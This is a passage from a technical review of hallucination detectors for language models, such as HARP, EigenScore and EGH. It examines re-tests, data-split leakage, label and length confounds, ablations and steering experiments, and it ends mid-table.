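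Semantic entropy's reported accuracy varies just as much, even though the method requires no training. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, Park and colleagues report an AUROC of 68.7%, while Phillips and colleagues, who sampled twenty answers per question, report 76.9%. With Qwen-2.5-7B, Park and colleagues report 58.7% and the HARP paper reports 76.1%. This 17.4-point difference is larger than HARP's lead over semantic entropy on the same dataset. The settings used to run a competing detector can matter as much as the choice of detector, so the leads of a few points that most of these papers report are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

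## What independent re-tests found

Several 2026 studies run many detectors on the same data, which avoids the mismatched labels and settings of the original papers. One re-tests HARP and four re-test EigenScore. None tests EGH, but one reports a fault in HaluEval, the benchmark used for most of EGH's results.

### HARP on questions it has not seen

Sharma and colleagues re-tested HARP and published the results in October 2026 together with LOTUS, their own trained detector, so they had an interest in HARP doing badly. For each of nine middle layers, LOTUS records the highest value that each number in the hidden state reaches across the answer's tokens, the 5th and 95th percentiles of those values, and the same percentiles for the changes from one layer to the next. It compresses these statistics to 896 numbers without using labels. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many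 decision trees, then learns from labelled answers to turn these numbers into a score.

Sharma and colleagues repeated HARP's original procedure and mostly reproduced its results. They used the same two models and four datasets as the HARP paper, generated ten answers per question, and labelled them by HARP's rule. They then ran HARP's released code on these answers, changing only two settings that select the hardware. On Qwen, a single run came within 3.5 points of every published AUROC and was 0.2 points higher on average. On LLaMA, the average over five runs was 3.1 points below the published scores, and they could not identify why.

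The trouble is in the procedure. HARP's code uses an answer-level split, which pools the answers and assigns about three quarters of them to training and the rest to testing. A question with ten answers stays on one side only if all ten happen to land there. The chance that it appears on both sides is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 1 - 0.0563 - 0.000001 \approx 0.944$$

This figure applies to "known" questions, those the model answered correctly at least once, because only they are eligible for training. Sharma and colleagues found an overlap of between 92.6% and 95.7% on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA.

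The test answers are new to the detector, but most of the known questions also appear in the training data. If the model got a question mostly wrong there, a detector that recognises the question can flag its test answers without evaluating them. There may also be a second shortcut, which the paper does not discuss. The test set includes every answer to the questions the model never got right, and none of those questions appear in training, so a detector could flag any unfamiliar question and nearly always be correct.

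A question-level split removes both shortcuts by keeping all answers to a question on one side. These are HARP's AUROCs (%) under each split, averaged over five runs, next to the best label-free detector on the same questions:

| Model and dataset | HARP, answer-level | HARP, question-level | Best label-free detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 92.50 | 88.75 | 75.42 (perplexity) |
| Qwen, TyDiQA | 91.75 | 79.90 | 72.86 (lexical similarity) |
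| Qwen, NQ-Open | 81.03 | 67.73 | 65.95 (lexical similarity) |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 85.16 | 77.54 | 65.36 (perplexity) |
| LLaMA, TriviaQA | 88.08 | 82.54 | 71.35 (HaloScope) |
| LLaMA, TyDiQA | 85.65 | 74.99 | 62.81 (semantic entropy) |
| LLaMA, NQ-Open | 86.56 | 80.56 | 71.34 (EigenScore) |
| LLaMA, TruthfulQA | 84.84 | 79.58 | 69.37 (HaloScope) |

HARP loses between 3.8 and 13.3 points. The largest loss is on NQ-Open with Qwen, where the test set contained only about 280 correct answers. That fits the second shortcut, since the model never answered most of those test questions correctly.

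HARP still beats every label-free detector in all eight settings, by 7 to 13 points in seven of them. On NQ-Open with Qwen, the lead is only 1.8 points, smaller than the standard deviation of HARP's score across runs. A developer with labels from the same dataset can therefore expect HARP to do better on new questions than semantic entropy or EigenScore, though by less than the original paper suggests.

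HARP has not kept its lead over other trained detectors. LOTUS beat it in all eight settings, by 2.2 to 11.6 points. LOTUS's score also depends on how the data is split, and would have been 2.4 to 11.9 points higher with an answer-level split. ACT-ViT, which adapts a neural network design from image recognition to hidden states from many layers and tokens, also beat HARP in every setting. That result is harder to attribute to self-interest, because a different group invented ACT-ViT.

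In another LOTUS experiment, Sharma and colleagues replaced their learned compression with random directions and still got AUROCs of 82.9% on TruthfulQA and 85.4% on TyDiQA with Qwen, and 84.3% and 77.2% with LLaMA. All four are higher than HARP's scores under the same split. This shows that good detection doesn't require the part of the last hidden state that HARP singles out. It doesn't show that HARP's directions are worse than random ones, because the two methods also use different layers and classifiers.

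### Telling apart answers to the same question

A question-level split does not stop a detector from doing well by recognising which questions are hard. Suppose the model answers question A correctly nine times out of ten and question B correctly once out of ten. A detector gives every answer to B the same high score and every answer to A the same low score. There are 10 hallucinated and 10 correct answers, which make 100 pairs:

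- In 81 pairs, the hallucinated answer comes from B and the correct one from A, so the order is right.
- In one pair, the hallucinated answer comes from A and the correct one from B, so the order is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both answers come from the same question, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 90%. The within-question AUROC uses only the 18 ties, so it is 50%.

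Sharma and colleagues report within-question AUROCs (%) on two datasets, all with a question-level split:

| Detector and measure | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, TyDiQA | LLaMA, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP, pooled | 77.5 | 79.9 | 79.6 | 75.0 |
| HARP, within-question | 67.8 | 82.7 | 67.8 | 75.9 |
| ACT-ViT, within-question | 78.5 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| LOTUS, within-question | 82.1 | 88.1 | 82.7 | 81.3 |

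On TruthfulQA, HARP's score falls by 10 to 12 points, so a good part of its pooled result there comes from differences between questions. On TyDiQA, where the prompt includes a passage, the score doesn't fall. In every case HARP scores well above 50%, the most that EigenScore or semantic entropy can achieve.

Recognising hard questions is enough for a system that shows one answer and adds a warning when needed, but a system that generates ten answers to the same question and keeps the best one has to tell those answers apart.

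Within-question AUROC can't show whether HARP detects errors that the model repeats every time. Calculating it requires at least one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question, which excludes questions that the model always gets wrong. Pooled AUROC includes those questions but mixes them with all the others.

### Labels made by word overlap

Sharma and colleagues' re-test of HARP used nearly the same labeling rule as HARP. They compared their labels with those from HARP's released code on 148,270 answers from Qwen, and the two sets agreed on more than 99% of the answers in every dataset. This agreement makes the comparison fair to HARP, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct, because both rules would mislabel the same answers.

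*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines errors in labels made by word overlap, which can reward a detector for measuring an answer's length instead of its truth. Suppose a model gives 50 wrong answers and 50 correct ones, and half of each group are full sentences while the rest are one or two words. Because the reference answers are short, the overlap rule wrongly labels all 25 long correct answers as hallucinations. A detector that measures only length, and scores long answers higher, has an AUROC of 50% when tested against the true labels. The faulty labels, however, mark 75 answers as hallucinations, 50 of them long, and only 25 short answers as correct. The detector now ranks two thirds of the hallucination-correct pairs in the right order and ties on the rest, which count as half, so its AUROC rises to 83%.

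Any detector whose score tends to rise with length could gain in this way. HARP may be one, because it takes the highest score among an answer's tokens. Its labels are less affected by length than pure ROUGE-L labels, since a long answer can also pass the BLEURT test.

OpenHalDet avoids word overlap by having GPT-4o-mini label the answers. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets that range from trivia to code and tool use. Four models generated the answers, with five extra samples per question for the detectors that need them. HARP, effective rank and geometric volume are not among the 16. Averaged over the question-answering datasets, some of the AUROCs (%) were:

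| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 76.0 | 71.2 | 66.6 | 67.2 |
| Lexical similarity | 65.7 | 71.0 | 59.5 | 60.9 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.5 | 66.0 | 59.0 | 58.7 |
| EigenScore | 62.0 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| SAPLMA (trained) | 81.0 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 74.0 |

EigenScore and semantic entropy score within 1.5 points of each other on every model, consistent with the near-tie Wang and colleagues found. Both score well below perplexity, which needs only one answer. SAPLMA, the probe that was EGH's main rival, scores 12 to 22 points higher than EigenScore.

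These figures may understate EigenScore's performance because the benchmark samples five answers instead of ten. Results also differ outside question answering. On code generation, EigenScore had the highest AUROC of any detector with Llama-3.1-8B (72.1%) and was within 0.01 points of the highest with Llama-3.2-3B (77.4%), but it got only 53.7% with Qwen3-14B.

No family of detectors did best in every test. With Llama-3.2-3B, methods that use probabilities averaged 66.5%, those that use only text 66.1%, and those that use hidden states 65.9%. Individual hidden-state detectors ranged from 56.7% to 75.5%. Access to hidden states raises the best achievable score, but a detector with a poor formula may not benefit from it.

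The lowest scores in OpenHalDet may be inflated. The main results include more than 500 AUROCs, many within a few points of 50%, but none below 50%. Detectors with no real ability should fall below 50% about half the time. Perhaps the software reversed the scores of any detector that did worse than chance, which a developer could do only with labelled answers.

### HaluEval and what it means for EGH

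In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from how researchers build the datasets. They tested 22 methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few of those methods on eleven more models with two of the datasets. For four datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one.

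To see how much such a prompt reveals, they built a baseline that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers without using the model's internals. This baseline reached an AUROC of 98% on HaluEval. Their own trained detector, DRIFT, uses the changes in an answer's hidden states between several upper layers. It reached 96% on HaluEval but only 62% when they replaced the supplied answers with ones the model generated freely.

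This finding applies only partly to EGH. EGH's input contains the question and one answer, so its classifier cannot look up the correct answer in the prompt or use the reference that the text-only baseline relies on. The 62% comes from a different detector with a different input, so it does not estimate how well EGH would do on freely generated answers.

The suspicion that HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers differ in style does carry over. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers on request, and a classifier trained on a tenth of the data, as EGH's is, could learn the difference in style without learning anything about truth.

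A second study gives some support to that suspicion. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on a cheap graphics card. Each prompt held one answer, as EGH's do. Simple probes separated correct from hallucinated answers in HaluEval's question-answering set with an AUROC of 99.7–99.8%. A measure of how evenly the answer's last token spreads its attention in the first layer still reached 87–94%.

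Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the supplied passage supports the answer. But the first layer has done very little processing, and attention tends to spread more evenly over longer texts, so answer length could also explain the result. A test that controls for length would distinguish between these explanations.

EGH's 97% accuracy on HaluEval's question answering is therefore weak evidence that it detects hallucinations in general use. Its lead over SAPLMA is small, at about two points, but a little more reliable because both classifiers had access to the same clues. EGH's weaker results on human-labelled passages from GPT-3 are a better guide to general use, at least when it trains on some of those passages, because those results do not depend on HaluEval's pairs.

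### Sampling-based detectors in the same tests

On HaluBench, a question-answering dataset covering several fields, Hussain and Kantarcioglu report an AUROC of 91% for both SAPLMA and DRIFT with Llama-3.3-70B. Each method averaged 88% across all twelve models. The HaluBench prompts did not contain a pair of answers. Most label-free methods did far worse, with 50% for EigenScore, 54% for SelfCheckGPT and no more than 67% for the others.

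The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. The text-only baseline reached 77% on HaluBench, although the paper elsewhere describes it as at chance on such data. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from wording here too.

The 50% for EigenScore also deserves little weight, because the paper leaves unclear how the ten answers were sampled. According to its appendix, all text generation ran at temperature 0. If that included the sampled answers, all ten would be practically identical, and EigenScore would have no disagreement to measure. However, another method in the same tests scored 82% on HaluBench using the variation in hidden states across ten samples, which would hardly be possible if the samples did not vary.

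Aiersilan found an even wider gap. Probes reached 90–100% on four datasets, while EigenScore and two measures of agreement between samples never exceeded 54.1%. As the paper acknowledges, this is almost no evidence of how well sampling-based detectors work. The test was whether each method could tell if an answer supplied by the dataset was true, but the sampling methods weren't given those answers and measured only how much the model's own answers varied.

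Each prompt appears once with a true answer and once with a false one, so a score that depends only on the prompt cannot rank one above the other. Such a score must therefore get 50%, the same as semantic entropy gets within a question.

The probes' scores are probably too high. Aiersilan split the items into training and test sets by class rather than by question, so a true answer can be in the training set while the false answer to the same question is in the test set. The set of artificial statements, where probes reached 99.8–100%, also contains repeats. It has 200 true and 200 false items but draws on only 78 facts, with one true and one false statement for each. Many statements must therefore appear more than once, and copies of a test item could easily be in the training data.

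### Why two studies disagree about RAGTruth

RAGTruth is a stricter test because people labelled the answers and the hallucinations are claims that the retrieved documents do not support. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that no method did significantly better than chance on it, and they call it an unsolved benchmark for detectors based on hidden states. Five months later, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, reported AUROCs of 87.9–89.4% on the same dataset with nothing more elaborate than logistic regression. The designs differ in several ways:

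| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training answers | About 400 | 15,090 |
| Test answers | About 100 | 2,700 |
| Model that reads the answer | Llama-3.3-70B, compressed to 4 bits | Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, at 16 bits |
| Layers | SAPLMA: one; DRIFT: four, at 60–85% of the depth | One, at 50–58% of the depth |
| Tokens | SAPLMA: the last; DRIFT: the average | The average |
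| Numbers per answer | DRIFT: 49,164 | 512 |
| AUROC | About 47% for SAPLMA and DRIFT | 87.9–89.4% |

Rathmayr and colleagues varied some of these choices one at a time. Using the second-last token instead of the average lowered the AUROC by 10 to 12 points, and using the last layer instead of a middle one lowered it by 5 to 8. Without the reduction to 512 numbers, the classifier nearly memorised its training data. Its AUROC was up to 99.95% on the training answers but only 79–85% on the test. Stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, fixed this just as well, so the classifier needs some way to limit overfitting, but not necessarily the reduction.

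None of these changes brings the probe near 47%. The largest remaining difference is the amount of data. DRIFT had more than a hundred input numbers for every training answer, which makes it easy to memorise the training set. The test set was also small, and with about 100 answers a useless detector could score anywhere from roughly 38% to 62% by chance. But chance alone can't explain a drop from 88% to 47%, and about 400 training answers were enough to reach 91% on HaluBench. Compression to 4 bits is also an unlikely explanation, because Aiersilan's probes worked well at that precision. Part of the gap remains unexplained.

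Other results support *Grounding Probes*. In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues had the tested models write new answers to RAGTruth's prompts and reported 70–78% for SAPLMA and 53–56% for EigenScore. Rathmayr and colleagues also list earlier published scores of 80.3% for SAPLMA and 85.7% for LUMINA, each on answers from only some of the models. The results table in *PARALLAX* contradicts the claim that all methods fail, because the method that uses variation across ten samples has an AUROC of 78% on RAGTruth. EigenScore performs poorly on RAGTruth, but detectors that learn from labels can work.

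The 89.4% somewhat overstates how well the probe detects hallucinations. Six models wrote RAGTruth's answers, and the share with hallucinations runs from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral-7B, so a detector can score higher by recognising which model wrote an answer, just as it can by recognising hard questions. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed the AUROC separately for each model's answers and averaged the six results, their best probe's score fell from 89.4% to 85.7%. Answer length had a smaller effect. Length alone gives an AUROC of 66.4%, but comparing only answers of similar length lowered the probe's score by 1.3 points.

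*Grounding Probes* also adds evidence that a probe can detect hallucinations when one model reads another's answers. Rathmayr and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that probes a model other than the writer, but EGH did this in 2024 on texts by ChatGPT. The *Grounding Probes* results are better evidence than EGH's because human labels are harder to exploit than HaluEval's pairs. Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each reading model directly whether the answer contained anything that the documents didn't support. The model's stated probability of "yes" gave an AUROC of 42–73%, at least 16 points below the probe on the same model's hidden states. They tried only one prompt and did not tune it, so a better question might narrow the gap.

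## Experiments that test what the geometric scores respond to

A high AUROC shows that a score differs between correct and hallucinated answers, but not why. Hallucinated answers can also be longer, differ in style or come from harder questions. Several groups have therefore changed one thing at a time, either in the answers or in the detector, and measured the effect on the scores.

### Answers altered in one respect

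For *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, first presented at a workshop in 2025, Eric Yeats and colleagues wrote the test answers themselves. They started from 550 questions with numeric answers: 400 multiplications, 70 questions about the years of historical events, and 80 that ask how often a word occurs in a list. Every correct answer follows one template, as in "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438." They then altered it in five ways:

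- Incorrectness: they changed the number.
- Low confidence: they put "probably", "maybe" or "not" before the number.
- Irrelevance: they kept the answer but changed the question in the prompt.
- Incoherence: they repeated the sentence two to four times with different numbers, of which only the last was correct.
- Incompleteness: they cut the answer off after 90%, 80% or 70% of its length.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct read each text, and the researchers computed three label-free scores from its internal data. The hidden score is the log-determinant of the matrix of similarities between tokens, divided by the number of tokens. Matrix entropy turns the eigenvalues of the same matrix into shares that add up to 1 and takes their entropy. The attention score averages the logarithm of the attention that each token gives to itself. These are the AUROCs (%) for the strongest version of each alteration,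 with the three subjects combined:

| Alteration | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 57 | 56 | 60 |
| "Not" before the number | 69 | 59 | 66 |
| Question from another subject | 94 | 81 | 96 |
| Sentence repeated with contradictory numbers | 3 | 100 | 8 |
| Answer cut off at 70% | 83 | 39 | 83 |

The hidden and attention scores respond strongly to irrelevance, and matrix entropy responds strongly to incoherence. A wrong number, the alteration closest to a factual hallucination, has the weakest effect on the hidden and attention scores and only a small effect on matrix entropy. These figures are slightly inflated because each comes from the layer with the highest AUROC.

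The scores with 3% and 8% for incoherence do respond to it, but by falling almost every time, so a detector that flags high values would rate the contradictory answers as the safest. The "low confidence" row is misleading because "The answer is not 2438" denies the correct answer rather than stating it hesitantly.

The study did not test EigenScore, HARP or EGH. EigenScore need not react in the same way, because it compares whole answers.

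### Repetition and length

Some of these effects may come from repeated text rather than from meaning. A relevant answer in this template quotes the question word for word, so its tokens can attend to the earlier copy in the prompt and attend less to themselves. An irrelevant answer quotes a question that is not in the prompt, so it has no earlier copy to attend to, and its attention score is higher. An incoherent answer repeats its own sentence several times, and its score is very low. Repetition could therefore explain both results, and could similarly affect the hidden score if that score covers the prompt as well as the answer. The hidden score detected irrelevance best in the first layer, where the model has done little processing, which also suggests that the score depends on wording.

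The length of a text limits its matrix entropy, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of tokens (3.0 for 20 tokens and 4.4 for 80). On the multiplications, where the unaltered texts are all about equally long, its AUROC was 99% for the repeated sentences and 0% for the answers that were cut off. A detector that only counted tokens would get practically the same results. *D-Score* acknowledges that its own measure can never exceed the number of tokens, and recommends reporting results separately for answers of different lengths.

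Answer length can also affect detection outside artificial templates. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) divided one dataset's answers into fifths by length. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, and an attention score's performance ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, improving with length. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such trend. The paper concludes that length affects some results but does not explain the performance of every detector.

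Kinds of hallucination are also harder to separate without such extreme alterations. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) induced each of three types with its own set of 15 prompts and repeated the experiment 20 times. Of the geometric measures, the length of the hidden-state vectors came closest to distinguishing the types, but the difference was statistically significant in only three of the 20 runs. With so few prompts, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

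### The effect of subject area

In experiments by Yeats and colleagues, the subject of a question often affected the scores more than the truth of the answer did. For the largest numerical errors, the hidden score's AUROC was 92% on multiplication, 69% on history and 53% on counting, but 57% when the three subjects were combined.

The combined AUROC is low because scores normally fall in different ranges for different subjects. For example, a correct multiplication might score 1 and a wrong one 2, while a correct date scores 5 and a wrong one 6. The detector would be perfect within each subject, but the combined AUROC would be only 75% because the wrong multiplication scores below the correct date. Differences between questions raised the AUROC in the re-tests. Here they mostly hide the effect of a wrong number, because each subject has both correct and wrong versions of its answers.

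The proposed remedy compares each answer with altered copies of itself. It makes six copies in which the number is 1, 2 or 5 higher or lower, and computes the score for each. If *f* is the original answer's score, and μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the copies' scores, the normalised score is

$$f^* = \frac{f - \mu}{s}$$

A correct answer should score lower than its copies, because they are all wrong. With the subjects combined, normalisation raised the AUROC on the smallest errors from about 56% to 96% for the hidden score and matrix entropy, and from 55% to 89% for the attention score.

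This is a large improvement, but it depends on the model recognising the right number. If a model has learned the wrong year for an event, that year may well get a lower score than the years around it, and the detector would accept it as correct. The experiment doesn't cover this case because the incorrect numbers came from the researchers rather than the model. The method also needs plausible alternatives to the answer, which are easy to generate for a number, but for an answer like "Canberra" the software would have to supply other cities.

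### Is the signal a single direction?

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) argue that the pattern a trained detector relies on in the hidden states is mostly simple. They fed correct and hallucinated answers from TruthfulQA, HaluEval's dialogues and FaithDial, a set of information-seeking conversations, to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each answer, they took the last token's hidden state at the best layer. The mean shift is the average state of the hallucinated answers minus the average state of the correct ones.

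They then trained linear classifiers, which multiply each number in the state by a fixed weight and add up the results. The average AUROCs (%) over the nine combinations of model and dataset were:

| What the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The whole state, with regularisation | 95.2 |
| The whole state, without regularisation | 92.8 |
| The mean-shift direction and four others | 89.1 |
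| The mean-shift direction only | 83.4 |
| Everything except the mean-shift direction | 49.9 |

Lee and colleagues take the fall to 49.9% as evidence that the mean shift is necessary for detection, but this result is practically guaranteed for a linear classifier. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that when two groups have the same average, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess. Removing the direction that separates the two averages makes them equal, and *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) points out that with two groups, removing any other single direction does not. The difference between two averages is always a single direction, even if thousands of numbers in the state contribute to it.

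The removal may also leave information that a linear classifier can't detect. Suppose one number in the state is 0 for every correct answer and is equally often −1 or 1 for hallucinated ones. Both groups average 0, so a linear classifier fails, but a rule that checks whether the number is 0 separates them perfectly. Lee and colleagues don't report testing a non-linear classifier after the removal, though on intact states a small neural network did no better than the linear classifier.

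The 83.4% is more informative because it is not mathematically guaranteed. One number per answer can detect most of the hallucinations in these datasets. Still, it puts 16.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the best linear classifier, so the mean shift misses much of the signal.

The other directions can help by cancelling noise. Suppose the first number in a state is the signal plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The averages differ only in the first number, but subtracting the second from it recovers the signal exactly. Shrinkage linear discriminant analysis, which estimates such relationships, reached 92.0%, closing 73% of the gap between the mean shift and the best linear classifier. This supports the view that much of the apparent complexity is noise that a linear method can remove.

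Lee and colleagues also built twelve more complex alternatives to test particular ideas, not to compete with the best published detectors, and did not include HARP or EGH. Eleven of the alternatives have scores on the same kind of data they were trained on, ranging from 68.0% to 89.0%. The comparison shows that the added complexity is unnecessary on this data, but it does not show which methods work best in ordinary use.

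### Supplied answers and the model's own answers

Lee and colleagues use what they call a paired-example design, in which the datasets supply both the correct and the hallucinated answers and the model only reads them. Every detector is therefore tested on the same material, but the two groups of answers may also differ in writing style.

Answer length alone gave an AUROC of 51–61%, and adjusting for it changed the probe's results by at most 0.3 percentage points. That rules out length as the main explanation, but not vocabulary or tone. The data split could also have helped the probes. The study used 4,135 answers to TruthfulQA's 817 questions, but the paper describes only a split balanced by label, so answers to the same question may appear in both the training and test data.

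A small pilot shows how much the results depend on whether the answers are supplied or written by the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 817 answers to TruthfulQA questions, of which 447 were correct and 370 hallucinated. The mean-shift direction from the supplied answers had an AUROC of 47.7% on these, slightly worse than guessing. It was also nearly perpendicular to the mean shift calculated from the model's own answers. The model's own errors may still have a simple pattern, but it isn't the one that Lee and colleagues measured.

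### Removing parts of EGH and HARP

An ablation removes or replaces part of a method to show what that part contributes. In Hu and colleagues' ablation of EGH, adding the gradient to the difference between hidden states raised accuracy on HaluEval's dialogue task by only 0.9 points. An equal mixture of the two did almost as well as the best mixture (77.12% against 77.39%), so the exact weight matters little.

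The gain from adding the gradient is small, given that the paper's main results list 77.10% for what appears to be the same set-up as the 77.39%. The best mixture gives the difference a heavy weight, and Hu and colleagues infer from this that the difference contributes most. The weights alone can't show this, because they also depend on how large the numbers in each vector are. Better evidence is that the difference alone was 2.3 points more accurate than the gradient alone.

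The difference alone also did about three points better than SAPLMA, which uses the ordinary state. This suggests that most of EGH's lead on this task comes from subtracting the state computed without the question. But the two detectors may also differ in their classifiers and other settings, so a cleaner test would give EGH's own classifier the ordinary state.

For HARP, Hu and colleagues compared the chosen directions with unprojected states of the same size and with random directions, on two datasets for each model. The AUROCs (%) were:

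| Features | Qwen, NQ Open | Qwen, TruthfulQA | LLaMA, NQ Open | LLaMA, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 62.9 | 70.7 | 70.4 | 73.5 |
| Random directions | 67.6 | 68.6 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| HARP's directions | 84.0 | 88.1 | 89.4 | 88.5 |

HARP's directions beat the better alternative by 13 to 19 points. Both alternatives are more or less arbitrary selections from the state, yet their scores differ by 11 points on NQ Open with LLaMA. The scores may therefore depend heavily on which directions the software draws, and Hu and colleagues do not report results for repeated draws.

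The ablation shows that HARP's directions worked better under the paper's procedure, but it doesn't show that they contain reasoning. They might make it easier to recognise questions from training, which would raise the score under HARP's answer-level split. In the re-test by Sharma and colleagues, HARP scored only 67.7% on new questions from NQ Open with Qwen, almost the same as the random directions scored in the table. Nobody appears to have repeated the ablation with a question-level split, so it is unclear how much of HARP's advantage over random directions would remain.

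### Middle layers and the last layer

Tests that change only the layer a detector uses suggest that relying on the last layer makes HARP less effective. In tests by Lee and colleagues, a linear classifier averaged 91.8% on the last layer, 94.1% on the middle one and 95.2% on the best one. EigenScore also performed better at middle layers, though Chen and colleagues plotted these results only for LLaMA-7B on CoQA.

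Sharma and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each layer of Qwen, using only the highest values among LOTUS's statistics. On TyDiQA, the AUROC rose from 76.5% before the first layer to 88.2% in the middle, then fell to 83.3% at the last layer. On TruthfulQA, the corresponding figures were 82.3%, 87.5% and 83.4%.

The 82.3% is surprisingly high because, before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on which token it is. The classifier can use which words the answer contains, but not how they relate to each other or to the question. Much of the success on TruthfulQA may come from vocabulary. HARP scored 77.5% on that dataset with Qwen when Sharma and colleagues tested it on new questions, although with a different classifier and data split.

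The best layers also depend on the model. LOTUS normally uses layers 15 to 23 in both models, but earlier layers did better with LLaMA. Layers 3 to 11 reached 91.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 89.4% for the usual layers, and layers 7 to 15 reached 85.6% on TyDiQA, compared with 82.5%. The last nine layers did worst on both datasets. None of these experiments applied HARP's projection to an earlier layer, so they do not show that HARP would improve there.

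### Variety among hallucinated answers

Sharma and colleagues also measured how varied the states of correct and hallucinated answers are. They used Qwen's answers to TyDiQA and represented each answer at a given layer by the same highest values. They computed each group's covariance matrix and its effective rank, here from the shares of the eigenvalues rather than the singular values. Across the nine layers that LOTUS uses, the effective rank of the hallucinated answers was 2.01 to 2.22 times that of an equal number of correct ones.

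Part of this difference may arise because the hallucinated answers cover a wider range of questions, including those the model never answered correctly. Sharma and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with one correct and one hallucinated answer to each question that had both. The ratio fell to between 1.52 and 1.60, so the difference in questions explains roughly half of the extra variety.

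This spread is measured across answers to many questions, whereas EigenScore measures the spread among answers to one question. If a model gave one wrong answer to each of a hundred questions and repeated it every time, EigenScore would show no disagreement on any question, but the hundred wrong answers could still vary widely. The ratio also can't be used as a detector, because this kind of effective rank can't be computed for a single new answer.

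The remaining difference may mostly reflect more varied wording among hallucinated answers. The labelling rule accepts answers that closely match a reference, so correct answers tend to resemble short references, while hallucinated answers can take almost any form. Consistent with this, the ratio was largest before the first layer, where only the choice of tokens matters and detection was weak.

Lee and colleagues seem to contradict this result, reporting that the eigenvalues of the two groups are nearly identical on TruthfulQA, with correlations above 0.96. But they compared only the 20 largest eigenvalues, and two lists sorted in descending order usually correlate strongly even if one falls much faster than the other. The answers they tested also came from the dataset rather than from the model, so both findings could be right.

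### Detecting an error and causing it

When researchers edit a text and its score changes, the edit caused the change, though it may be unclear which aspect of the text was responsible. Ablations show which information helps a classifier. Neither kind of experiment shows that the pattern in the hidden states makes the model hallucinate. To test that, researchers must change the hidden states while the model runs and see whether its answers change.

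Lee and colleagues added different amounts of the mean-shift direction to the states at layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B and had the model answer TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions. Accuracy differed by 5.8 percentage points between the two extreme amounts, while ten random directions all gave accuracies between 32.1% and 34.2%. The model's answers to these questions therefore seem to depend on something along the mean-shift direction.

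The paper is unclear about the direction of the effect. It defines the mean shift as pointing from correct answers towards hallucinated ones, so adding it should make the model less truthful. But the paper says that adding it moves the states away from hallucination and improves accuracy. The software may use the opposite sign, but if it follows the printed definition, the result is the reverse of what the theory predicts.

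Lee and colleagues also tried the direction that the full linear classifier uses. Accuracy stayed between 32.5% and 33.0%, within the range for random directions. The best direction for detecting hallucinations therefore had no clear effect on the answers, as one would expect if it mostly reflects errors rather than causing them.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) studied other kinds of information in language models. Deleting the direction that a probe had found affected the models' behaviour more than deleting any of 200 random directions, but a newly trained probe could still recover the information from what remained. A direction can therefore influence a model's output without being the only place the model holds the relevant information.

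## What training data the detectors need and how well they carry over to new data

A trained detector can only learn from the errors in its examples. EGH and HARP are therefore more practical if a developer needs to collect few labelled answers and the classifier still works when the questions, the language or the model change.

### What EGH and HARP need

EGH needs questions, each with a labeled answer. For HaluEval, Xiaomeng Hu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each of the three specific tasks, using about 1,000 examples per task. They trained another on 500 replies to general requests, only about 80 of which contained hallucinations. The classifier has about 10.5 million weights when its input is LLaMA-2-7B's hidden states, and with so little data, a network that large can easily learn incidental features of its examples, such as writing style.

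Training HARP requires questions with reference answers, so that software can label ten generated answers per question by the ROUGE-L and BLEURT rule. Junjie Hu and colleagues generated the answers by beam search, which keeps several of the most likely continuations at each step, so the ten answers normally differ at least in wording. Even a question the model usually answers correctly can therefore supply some wrong answers for training.

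These automatic labels take almost no effort to produce on a benchmark. But a company's chat logs don't come with reference answers, so someone has to write them or judge the model's answers directly.

Both methods need a model with open weights, and a new classifier for each model whose states they use. States differ in length between models, and even when the lengths match, the same position would not carry the same information. For HARP, a developer must also recompute the directions from the new model's unembedding matrix. EGH is more flexible because one open model can process texts generated by many others, so a developer needs to retrain the classifier only when replacing the model that processes the texts.

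### Questions the model never gets right

HARP trains on three quarters of the answers to "known" questions, those the model got right at least once. It keeps all answers to the other, unknown questions out of training and uses them only for testing. Sharma and colleagues counted the known questions for Qwen:

| Dataset | Questions | Known to Qwen | Three quarters of the known |
|---|---|---|---|
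| NQ-Open | 3,610 | 360 | 270 |
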